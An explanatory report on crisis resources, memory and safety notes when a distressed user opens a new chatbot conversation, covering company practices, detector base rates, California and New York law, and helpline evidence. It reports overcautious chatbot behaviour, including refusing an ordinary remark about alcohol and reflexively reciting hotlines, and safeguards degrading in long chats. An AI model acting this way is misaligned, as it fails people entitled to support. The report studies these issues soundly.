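# Crisis resources, carried-over notes and friction when a user in distress starts a new chatbot conversation

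## What a fresh chat removes and what it keeps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Meta AI organize use into separate conversations, or chats, and a user can close one and open another within seconds. Some of the people who do this are thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, which would make about 1.35 million people if the share has held. OpenAI warns that events this rare are hard to detect and that its estimate may change materially. When one of these people opens a new chat, the chatbot may no longer have access to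 what they said in the last one, and the product's designers have to decide what, if anything, should happen then.

A fresh chat, or reset, is a new conversation that does not contain the text of the earlier one. The language model behind a chatbot does not itself retain information about users between messages. Each time someone sends a message, the application sends the model the developer's standing instructions, any stored information the application adds, the earlier messages in the chat, and the new message. A reset removes the earlier messages. Whether anything replaces them depends on the product and its settings.

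Suppose a woman named Mara tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she has been thinking about killing herself. The chatbot replies with sympathy and a helpline number. Twenty minutes later she opens a new chat and asks how to find a good permanent home for an elderly dog. Many people ask that because they are moving or have an allergy. But someone who had read the first chat would want to ask Mara about it, because arranging for a pet's future can be a sign that a person is preparing to die.

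### What reaches the model in the second chat

Suppose first that the product has no memory. The model receives only the developer's instructions and the question about the dog, and it will most likely give sensible advice about rehoming dogs. Its safeguards still run, but they can check only the new chat, which is harmless. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which models mostly coped with explicit suicide risk, but almost all struggled with subtler signals. The tests did not involve resets, but the finding is relevant because a reset without memory removes the explicit signs of Mara's distress and leaves the subtle ones.

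Persistent memory, meaning information about a user that the chatbot stores and uses in later conversations, changes this only sometimes. ChatGPT can draw on past chats and separately saved details, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that it does not retain every detail and looks for past context only when this is likely to improve a response. A question about dogs may therefore not call up a disclosure about suicide. Claude's memory is on by default for consumer accounts, but Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that it leaves out health and other sensitive subjects by default. A user can opt in to storing them. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old chats, but Mara has no reason to do this when asking about a dog. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that when memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information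 from earlier chats to personalise its answers. With memory on in all three, the same disclosure could reach the second chat in ChatGPT or Gemini but fail to reach it in Claude.

Remembering past conversations doesn't necessarily help either. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported that Meta AI's memory focused on the most worrying parts of teenagers' conversations, such as self-harm and extreme weight-loss goals, and repeatedly brought them up. Product teams build this kind of memory to make answers more personal, but hearing some personal details repeated can be bad for a person in distress.

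A safety note has the narrower purpose of carrying a short record of earlier signs of risk into later chats. OpenAI announced its own version, called safety summaries, in May 2026. With such a note, the model would receive Mara's question along with a line recording that she had spoken of suicide earlier that night. It could then help with the dog and also ask how she is. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains in general terms that a later conversation may appear benign without the earlier context.

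The remaining condition is a temporary chat, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's visible history and ordinary memory. It is not quite a blank slate. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* and privacy notice give the following rules for personal accounts in late 2026.

| Mode | What it can draw on besides its own messages | Copy the company keeps | Return to the chat later |
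|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Memories, custom instructions and plugins if the user picks "Personalized"; none of these under "Unpersonalized"; limited safety context in rare, high-risk situations under both | Up to 30 days | Only if the user saves it |
| Claude incognito chat | Profile preferences and styles, but no memory | 30 days | Not possible |
| Gemini temporary chat | No personalisation from memory | 72 hours | Not possible |

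Notebookcheck traced ChatGPT's choice between personalised and unpersonalised temporary chats to late August 2026 and found the menu even on a free account in Germany. Users have to choose before sending the first message and cannot switch afterwards. Turning personalisation off does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations for safety, so even if Mara picked the most private setting, the model might still receive a note about the night before. Claude's incognito mode and Gemini's temporary chat come closer to having no memory.

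The outcome also depends on which of the two conversations is temporary. If Mara disclosed her distress in a temporary chat and asked about the dog in an ordinary one, ChatGPT would not have created a memory from the disclosure, and Claude's search of past chats would not find it. OpenAI does not specify on its help page whether a safety summary can draw on a temporary chat.

Meta has gone furthest with Incognito Chat. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes it as running in an environment that even Meta cannot access, saving nothing, and making messages disappear by default. According to MacRumors (2026), WhatsApp head Will Cathcart told reporters that the model still refuses questions that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal and steers the conversation elsewhere. Those guardrails can act on what Mara types now. If Meta's description is right, no saved text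 will remain for anyone to use in writing a safety note later.

### What deletion removes

Mara might also delete the first chat, out of embarrassment or because someone else uses her phone. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for deletion from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats already stripped of identifying details and those OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons. Any saved memory from the chat remains until the user deletes it separately. For consumers, Claude similarly removes the chat but keeps the memory entries. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the contents for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* page. Deleting a Gemini chat stops its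 use for personalisation, but if human reviewers have examined the chat, Google keeps it for up to three years.

These rules cover both what a company stores and what the model receives, which are easy to confuse. A copy kept on a server for 30 days doesn't help Mara unless some system adds it, or a note drawn from it, to the text of her next chat. A memory entry that remains after she deletes the conversation can bring the subject back a week later, when she believes she has erased it.

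### Why people start afresh

Users often start a new chat because they have a new subject. They may also have to start one because the old chat has grown too long for the system to continue. Privacy is another reason, and the one that companies advertise. Google's product announcement *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* suggests using temporary chats for private questions and for trying out ideas outside one's usual style, but it is not a survey of users' motives. A user may also want to get away from a refusal, or from a chatbot that keeps returning to the helpline, and hope that a new conversation will go differently.

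A user can lose a chat without choosing to start a new one. Closing the app or locking the phone ends a Meta incognito session and removes its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). A person who puts the phone down to cry or answer the door comes back to a chatbot that no longer has the conversation.

A designer cannot tell which of these reasons applies from the reset alone, because the application registers only a new conversation in each case. A designer who treats every reset as a possible sign of danger will mostly interrupt people who want to talk about something else. Treating only some resets that way requires a record of what came before, so deciding how to respond to a reset also means deciding what the application should remember.

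### When a reset makes a conversation safer

A reset can also help the user. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that as a conversation grew, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade." In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. If Mara had stayed in her first chat until dawn, she might have reached that stage. A fresh chat would have returned her to a short exchange, where the safeguards worked best. OpenAI also acknowledged the opposite problem, writing that it was looking for ways to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

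OpenAI has since reported steady gains on long conversations, though the tests differ, so the figures can't be compared directly. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it announced that safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. By October 2026 newer models were following safety policy in roughly 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

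Outside evidence mostly points in the same direction. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, far fewer than a night of talking would produce. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of Mpathic, told Axios in May 2026 that advice still tended to get worse in long conversations. The models Axios named, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had successors.

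Even at 99% compliance, failures can occur in a very long chat. If each response had an independent 1% chance of departing from policy, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one departure. This is only a rough guide to how the risk grows with length, because real failures probably cluster and many would be minor. Starting a new chat arguably protected people more in August 2025 than it does now, because models have become more reliable in long chats. The person still loses as much context as before unless something carries it over. The published figures can't show whether the protection outweighs that loss, because they compare models with one another in long chats, not long chats with restarted ones.

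### What a designer can do

At a reset, a chatbot can show a crisis resource prompt, which is a message, banner or button that points a person to a helpline, an emergency service or other human help. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to findahelpline.com elsewhere. For a fresh chat, the designer has to choose whether to show the prompt at the start or only after a sign of risk appears in the new text. Without a note from the first chat, Mara's second chat may never contain such a sign.

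A designer can also carry information into the new chat, either through an automatic safety note or by asking the user what the chat should contain. Or the designer can let the new chat open without friction, meaning any step, delay or interruption that makes an action slower or more deliberate. This preserves the immediate access that is part of what draws people in crisis to a chatbot at one in the morning. To combine these options, the designer could let the chat open without delay and have the chatbot use a safety note without mentioning it, bringing up a helpline only if Mara's next questions gave it reason to.

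Whichever option a company picks, it can easily record that it acted. A server log can show that a banner appeared on Mara's screen at 1:24, but the entry is the same whether she rings the helpline or swipes the banner away. For the banner to help, she has to notice it, be willing to use it and reach someone who can help her. OpenAI's percentages are similarly limited, because they measure how often the model's replies meet the company's own standard and don't track what users did next. To find out whether a prompt helped, a company would need to know whether Mara contacted anyone, whether they answered, whether she was safer the following day, and whether the banner had taught her to leave suicide out of the next chat.

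## When a chatbot shows crisis resources

Mara's second chat contains only a question about rehoming a dog. The designer could have the chatbot show her a helpline based on her account history before she types anything, in response to her first message, or in response to something she writes later. The designer could also skip detection and keep a help button on the screen for everyone. Each choice gives the system different information and so leads to different mistakes.

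### Account history, before anything is typed

When a new chat opens, any information the system has about the user is old. It might be a stored memory, a safety note or a log entry from an earlier banner. A prompt based on that record would reach Mara before she mentioned the dog. It would also reach a nurse who had asked about a patient, a novelist who had been writing a suicidal character, and a man who was in crisis on Monday but has since seen his doctor. On a shared family tablet, it could reveal one person's distress to another. It would also miss anyone whose distress is new or who disclosed it in a mode that leaves no record for later chats.

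Outside its chatbot, Meta uses past behaviour to trigger alerts. According to its *Suicide prevention* page, Instagram notifies parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. Waiting for repeated searches avoids alerts about a teenager who searched once for a school essay, but it also misses one who searched once and was in danger.

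Among chatbots, ChatGPT's safety summaries come closest to a history trigger, but OpenAI says only that they shape the model's replies. It does not describe any helpline message that appears when Mara opens the chat.

### The first message

Once Mara sends her question, the system has a current message to examine. A first message that states an intention to die is among the easiest cases for a detector. Many first messages are harder to assess because they are short and have no surrounding context. For example, someone who asks for help with a goodbye letter may be changing jobs.

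In late 2025, Anthropic reported how its models answered single messages with no earlier conversation. The Claude 4.5 models, which newer ones have since replaced, responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of messages that showed clear risk and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. Anthropic also wrote a set of ambiguous messages, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, but its published percentages do not cover them. Mara's question would probably have counted as a harmless request, or at most as an ambiguous message. The figures describe the models' replies, and Anthropic uses a separate detector to decide when to show a banner.

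### Later messages

Over a conversation, the system can consider how one message changes the meaning of another. Clinicians work in a similar way. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One professional said that when she assesses suicidal thoughts, she asks whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has attempted suicide before, and she grows more concerned with each yes. She may also ask the person to rate their intent from one to five. A chatbot could gather these answers only over several exchanges. If Mara gave two of them and then opened a new chat, a system without a carried-over note would have to start again.

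More text doesn't guarantee better judgement. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, well below their scores on single messages. The two tests aren't equivalent, since the longer one also assessed whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Waiting for more evidence is also risky, because a person can close the app before the system has enough to act on.

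### A button that is always there

A permanent help button doesn't rely on detecting distress, so a novelist can't be mistaken for a person in danger. It also works for someone who writes nothing about their distress. But the person has to look for it, and someone who doesn't think of their situation as a crisis may never do so.

The most direct comparison of an interruption with a lasting button comes from a study of a self-injury app, not a general chatbot. Kruzan, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Mobile App for Young Adults with Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, showed prototypes to ten people aged 18 to 24 who had injured themselves on at least two days in the previous month. All ten wanted a clear route to crisis services. One participant, P7, imagined a pop-up in the corner of the screen with a speech bubble that would go away, leaving a button in case something later in the app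 upset the person. P7 thought this could make it "more into a comforting presence."

P7's design would call for the user's attention only once. The study had ten participants, too few to show how common this preference is, and the researchers excluded anyone at severe risk of suicide. They also recorded what participants wanted from an unfinished app, so nobody knows whether P7 would have pressed the button when in distress.

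Several participants wanted the app to check whether they were in crisis when they first opened it, which is the closest thing in the study to a prompt at the start of a new chat. But this app was for self-injury, and most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. P1, who liked the idea of a crisis check, also warned that regular questions about self-injury could backfire by reminding people who were recovering that they still thought about it.

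Participants also worried about who might see the screen. They wanted notifications that did not reveal the app's purpose and a quick way to hide the app. An onlooker may learn a great deal about the user from a banner that appears because of account history, but nothing from a button that every user sees. The button can also stay on the screen when someone starts a new chat, without the system recording why they might need it.

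### What the companies do now

In the companies' own descriptions, crisis prompts respond to what a conversation contains. None appears simply because a new chat has opened.

According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users may see a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" when its systems detect content that may relate to distress. The message leads to local helplines that OpenAI selects with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services. The trigger can be something the user types or a page they view in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, so in Atlas the message could appear before the user writes anything. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs people to emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

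Claude can offer a helpline in its reply, and a separate detector can place a banner on the screen. Under Anthropic's published self-harm protocol, the banner appears when someone may be expressing suicidal thoughts, wants to help another person, or is working with fiction that centres on suicide. The banner links to helplines through ThroughLine and, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, to a digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. A safety plan is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude's behaviour within a conversation, using accounts representing teenagers, and found that crisis resources appeared when testers signalled a crisis and that Claude stayed on the crisis when they tried to change the subject.

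After Claude's banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic does not specify whether that period applies to the chat or to the account. If it applies to the account, Mara could see the banner at one o'clock, open a new chat twenty minutes later, write explicitly about suicide and get no second banner, though Claude could still give her a helpline in its reply. If it applies to the chat, opening a new one would clear the timer, and her message would bring the banner back.

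Google's Gemini has something like P7's lasting button, but only after it detects a crisis. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel from which a user can call, text or chat with a crisis line or visit its website. Once the panel has appeared, the option to seek help stays visible for the rest of that conversation. Going by that description, a user who starts a new chat would lose the button until Gemini detects another sign of crisis. Google could fix this by keeping the button in later chats, and would need to store only the fact that the panel had appeared.

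When teenagers suggest they may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, Meta AI directs them to helplines and encourages them to speak to a parent or another trusted adult. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes new alerts to supervising parents. An automated system picks out the conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert. In July 2026 the company was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager seemed to be at imminent risk of suicide.

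The available accounts of Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, date from 2024 and may not describe the current product. The technology site Futurism reported that the company had told users certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would bring up a pop-up for the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quoted a similar commitment from the company's blog. But no pop-up appeared when Futurism's reporters told one character plainly that they were injuring themselves. Character.AI has since moved to bar most under-18s from talking with its chatbots, according to Dupré, also in Futurism.

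Smaller companion services describe the same approach. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* page describes a system that scans each message as it arrives and displays a referral when a user expresses an intention to self-harm. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), its chatbot, Pi, acknowledges the user's distress and offers local resources when it detects such content.

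### How often a flag is right

A detector for something rare produces many false alarms even if it is accurate. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where a very good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag.

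At OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15%, 1,500 of every million people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, figures invented for this example, would flag 1,425 of them and miss 75. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 people, or 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,410 people flagged would be at risk. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the wrong flags to about 1,000 and increase the share at risk to about 59%, but the detector would still miss 75 people.

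The 0.15% is a share of users over a week, not of new chats. Someone who writes about suicide in one conversation may open ten others that week about work or dinner, so the share among new chats is probably lower. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The next table shows the same invented detector applied to messages, and then to a group of users whose history suggests a much higher risk. The 10% in its last row is also invented.

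| What the detector checks | Share with signs of risk | Specificity | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 0.15% | 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Weekly users | 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
| Single messages | 0.05% | 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 5% |
| Single messages | 0.05% | 99.9% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
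| Users who recently disclosed suicidal intent | 10% | 99% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The last row shows why account history is useful even if a designer would never let it trigger a prompt by itself. The detector is no better than before, but it is applied to a group in which risk is much more common. But history can't make up for missing signs of risk in the new text. A sensitivity of 95% is plausible for explicit statements but much too high for questions about dogs.

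A designer can catch more people at risk by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. Across ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the example detector would miss about 67,500 people at risk. It would also wrongly flag almost 9 million others at 99% specificity, or about 900,000 at 99.9%.

How many wrong flags a company should accept depends on what a flag triggers. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is reasonable for a banner that a user can dismiss in a second. Some people flagged by mistake may even want the number for a friend. A mistaken message to a parent does more harm, and a mistaken visit from the police could do more still. Meta's human review therefore makes sense for parent alerts, but no company could easily have staff read 10 million conversations a week.

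In this example, "at risk" means only that a conversation contains explicit signs. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* draws on a workshop the nonprofit held in March 2026 with companies, clinicians and people with lived experience. It warns that any assessment predicts actual suicide or self-harm poorly. Even a detector that recognised every explicit statement would still be a poor guide to who will attempt suicide.

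### Complaints about misfired prompts

*Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complains that hotline numbers interrupted conversations in which the writer was recounting their own past, not asking for help. The prompts made the writer angrier and more distressed. The post proposes that ChatGPT distinguish autobiography from an active crisis, use softer responses before giving phone numbers, and let users report mistaken prompts and turn the prompts off.

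Letting users report misfires would take little work and would give OpenAI examples of its detector's mistakes. An off switch is riskier, because someone might use it when well and still have the prompts off when they next become suicidal. A permanent button in place of the off switch would let the person reach help without the interruptions.

Tang and colleagues heard similar complaints about safeguards in general. When one user remarked that alcohol tired him more as he aged, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. While another user was discussing prayer, the chatbot said, unprompted, that it could not break curses. Both examples show how a user can feel accused when a system misjudges an ordinary remark, although neither involves a suicide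 prompt. Users in the study wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it acted.

These accounts cannot show how often prompts misfire. The forum post comes from one person, and people rarely write to a company about a banner they dismissed and forgot. In the survey Tang and colleagues ran before their interviews, 13 of 32 users reported that a chatbot had refused them when they sought support. The researchers noted that the examples they had collected online for the survey were mostly negative, since satisfied users have less reason to post.

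### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla. Under the bill's text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing its companion chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content in order to let the chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

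Only one of the statute's two duties applies to a blank new chat. The operator must have a protocol in place before anyone can use the chatbot, but it has to show a referral only when the user expresses something that triggers that duty. Mara's first chat would have triggered it, and the company would have met it by giving her the helpline. Her question about the dog would not trigger it again. The statute refers to what "the user expresses" without limiting this to one conversation, but it does not expressly require the operator to repeat the referral after a reset.

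SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts customer service bots and some other tools. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law also requires operators to send break reminders at least every three hours to users they know are minors.

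New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services when they detect one. It also requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that the user is not communicating with a human. This notice does not have to include a helpline. The law defines a companion more narrowly than California does, and a California trade group cited by the Assembly committee wanted California to adopt New York's definition.

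In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, a stricter law for children. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must have a crisis protocol with specified referrals and take certain actions when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. They must also notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that companies must commission independent child safety audits and tell parents when a child disables safety settings. OpenAI publicly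 supported the bill.

Adam's Law also requires operators to turn off persistent conversational memory for child users by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and only a parent can turn it back on. This protects children from a chatbot that keeps bringing up old disclosures, but it could also leave a child's new chat with less information about earlier danger than an adult's would have. It is therefore important for anyone building a narrow safety note to know whether it counts as persistent conversational memory.

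Assembly Bill 1988 would go further by basing some of a chatbot's legal duties on a user's earlier expressions of distress. At the first credible sign that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to display a warning and the 988 line. If a second sign appeared within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill would require operators to judge such statements in context, not from keywords alone. If a user made the two statements in different chats, an operator could count both only by keeping some record of the first. The Assembly passed the bill to the Senate, which gave it a first reading on 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

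### Standard referrals and the case for a legal minimum

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that fear of liability already pushes companies towards a standard response, in which a chatbot talks at length with someone who feels sad but refuses or recites a hotline number if the same person asks about dying. A teenager opening up for the first time may take this as a rejection and not try again. The paper recommends modelling chatbots on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders trained to recognise a crisis, who stay with the person and work out a realistic next step together. It also proposes legal safe harbours, which would shield companies from some liability if they followed agreed guidelines for crisis support.

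The paper makes an argument and doesn't test any law, and several of its authors worked for Microsoft or for a company that sells suicide-prevention training. But the incentive it describes is easy to see in SB 243. The statute specifies one concrete action, a referral, and makes companies liable for damages if they violate it. A company can prove in court that a banner appeared, but it would find it much harder to prove that its chatbot responded kindly or that asking Mara a question first was the better choice. The easiest way to reduce legal risk is to show the banner early and often, and given the base rates, most of those banners would probably go to people who don't need them.

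SB 243 does not require the chatbot to refuse or end the conversation, though. It makes the referral one part of a protocol that companies can add to, so a company whose chatbot gives a hotline number and then stops responding has chosen to do the minimum. Anthropic's protocol combines the banner with an instruction that Claude remain supportive while encouraging human contact, which is close to what Kaveladze and colleagues recommend.

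The argument for that minimum is that companies may not show crisis resources without it. When Futurism tested Character.AI in 2024, the chatbot gave no helpline after a plain disclosure, even though the company had promised one. California had no law requiring it at the time. SB 243 lets an injured user enforce such a promise and requires each operator to publish its protocol, so outsiders can compare them. From July 2027, operators must also report on their protocols and referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The California Department of Public Health plans to use the data to make further policy recommendations.

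A minimum legal duty to show crisis resources is easiest to defend when a person has said outright that they want to die, because the chatbot then has good reason to offer a helpline number and the person loses little if they ignore it. A duty to show them in every new chat would be much harder to justify, not least because a company could comply with a line of small print that users would soon stop reading. A rule requiring a permanent help button would also cover every new chat, without interrupting anyone or requiring the company to record who had been in distress.

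## Whether people use the crisis resources they are shown

Suppose the designer shows Mara a helpline banner in her second chat. People drop out at every step between seeing such a banner and feeling better after talking to a counsellor, and most researchers have measured only one or two of those steps. The most relevant evidence comes from outside new chats: search engines, a peer-support app, two suicide prevention websites and a survey of people who use chatbots for emotional support.

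### What helplines do for people who reach them

A banner that sends people to a helpline is of little use unless the helpline helps them. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) says that crisis lines aim to reduce a person's distress and risk of suicide, and sometimes to connect them with further care. The scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) covers nine studies of telephone lifelines, from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon, and in all nine, callers' suicidal distress fell after the call.

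The nine studies measured distress in different ways, and several compared the caller's state before and after the conversation. People tend to call at a bad moment, and some would have felt calmer an hour later without calling anyone, so a before-and-after comparison includes that recovery in the helpline's apparent effect. Turning some callers away at random would isolate the helpline's effect most clearly, but this would be unethical. Mahmood, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes Used for the Evaluation of Mental Health Helplines*, treated the choice of measure as a problem and reviewed what evaluators had accepted as evidence.

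Chat services matter here as well, because someone typing to a chatbot may not want to speak aloud. Côté and Lane (2024), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, studied a website whose counsellors answer by chat. About a fifth of the users who answered the question said they planned to attempt suicide within minutes or hours. The counsellors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 conversations and no better after 10%, and were unsure about the rest. Users were more positive. Of 259 suicidal users who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 83% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed, and 77% felt more in control of their suicidal thoughts.

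Only about one user in ten returned the questionnaire, though, and someone who left the chat angry or in danger was probably less likely to do so. The counsellors' figure covers far more conversations, but the counsellors had to judge a stranger's mood from text. Together, the figures make it likely that many people feel better straight after a chat, but they don't show how many later attempted suicide.

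### From seeing a notice to making contact

Search engines began adding a helpline notice to the results of suicide-related searches in 2010. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) used search logs from 2016 and 2017 to see what people did after these searches. Google and Bing both showed the notices in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only Google showed them in Hong Kong and Taiwan, so the researchers could compare a search engine that had the notice with one that did not in those two places.

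Cheng and Yom-Tov detected no difference in how often people searched about suicide again, looked for methods or looked for help. Clicking on the notice made no detectable difference either. Of the people who clicked, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who did not. They concluded that the notices were not associated with harm and that any benefit to search behaviour was small.

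The study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In Hong Kong, 36% of Google users went on to search for methods, compared with 26% of Bing users, who saw no notice. A ten-point gap would be alarming if real, but the groups were so small that chance could explain it. In Taiwan, the gap was about two points in the opposite direction. In a separate analysis of Bing users, the statistical model could hardly separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the country, because Bing showed notices in some countries and not in others. The standard error for the notice's effect was nearly four times as large as the estimate itself.

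Later searches are also an ambiguous measure. Search logs don't show whether someone called the number, and a person who stops searching may have found help or may have harmed themselves. Cheng and Yom-Tov, for example, found that people whose first search stated a wish to kill themselves were less likely to search for methods afterwards. They suggested that these people might have found what they wanted the first time, or might already have acted.

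The share of suicide prevention pages among the ordinary search results did predict later searches for help. This is only an association, but it suggests that the material around a notice (in a chatbot, the model's reply) may influence people more than the notice does.

Researchers who buy search ads can count the clicks and calls that follow. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, ran an ad in the United States for 16 days in 2019. It appeared on suicide-related searches and linked to a page with the national hotline number. Google displayed the ad 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks (about 4% of displays) and 101 calls (about 0.6%), at a cost of $13.57 per call.

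The Quebec platform advertised in the same way to get people to start a chat. One campaign targeted searches about anxiety and depression, and the other targeted searches about suicide. Côté and Lane report that 0.38% of clicks on the first and 1.93% of clicks on the second led to a crisis chat, but their counts for the suicide campaign (55 chats from 2,647 clicks) give 2.1%.

| Campaign | Displays | Clicks | Contacts | Contacts per 10,000 displays |
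|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, suicide-related searches | 16,505 | 664 (4.0%) | 101 calls | 61 |
| Quebec, suicide keywords | 27,961 | 2,647 (9.5%) | 55 chats | 20 |
| Quebec, anxiety and depression keywords | 72,713 | 9,576 (13.2%) | 36 chats | 5 |

The campaign with the most clicks per display produced the fewest contacts. People searching about anxiety were probably looking for something to read, and many would have had no reason to contact a crisis counsellor. A company that judged its banner by clicks alone would have been wrong about which version was best at getting people to contact a counsellor.

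A prompt can lead to many calls even if only a small percentage of people who see it call. If the 1.35 million people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate each saw one prompt and called at the American ad's rate, about 8,000 of them would call. But people may respond differently to a chatbot banner than to a search ad, and nobody knows how many of the 101 American callers would have called without the ad. Google's own helpline banner was probably on the same page. Onie and colleagues describe their study as a randomised trial, but they randomised only which version of the website people saw after clicking, in a second campaign. The study had no comparison group that saw no ad.

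That second campaign ran in Australia in 2022 and sent people to a site with personal stories, calming activities and links to services. Google displayed its ads 120,881 times. People clicked 6,227 times, and 1,419 of those visits counted as engagement. A visit counted if the person followed a link to a service, downloaded a file or stayed for more than two minutes. Someone might stay that long because the page comforts them or because they have put the phone down. The 1,419 visits are therefore not comparable with the 101 calls.

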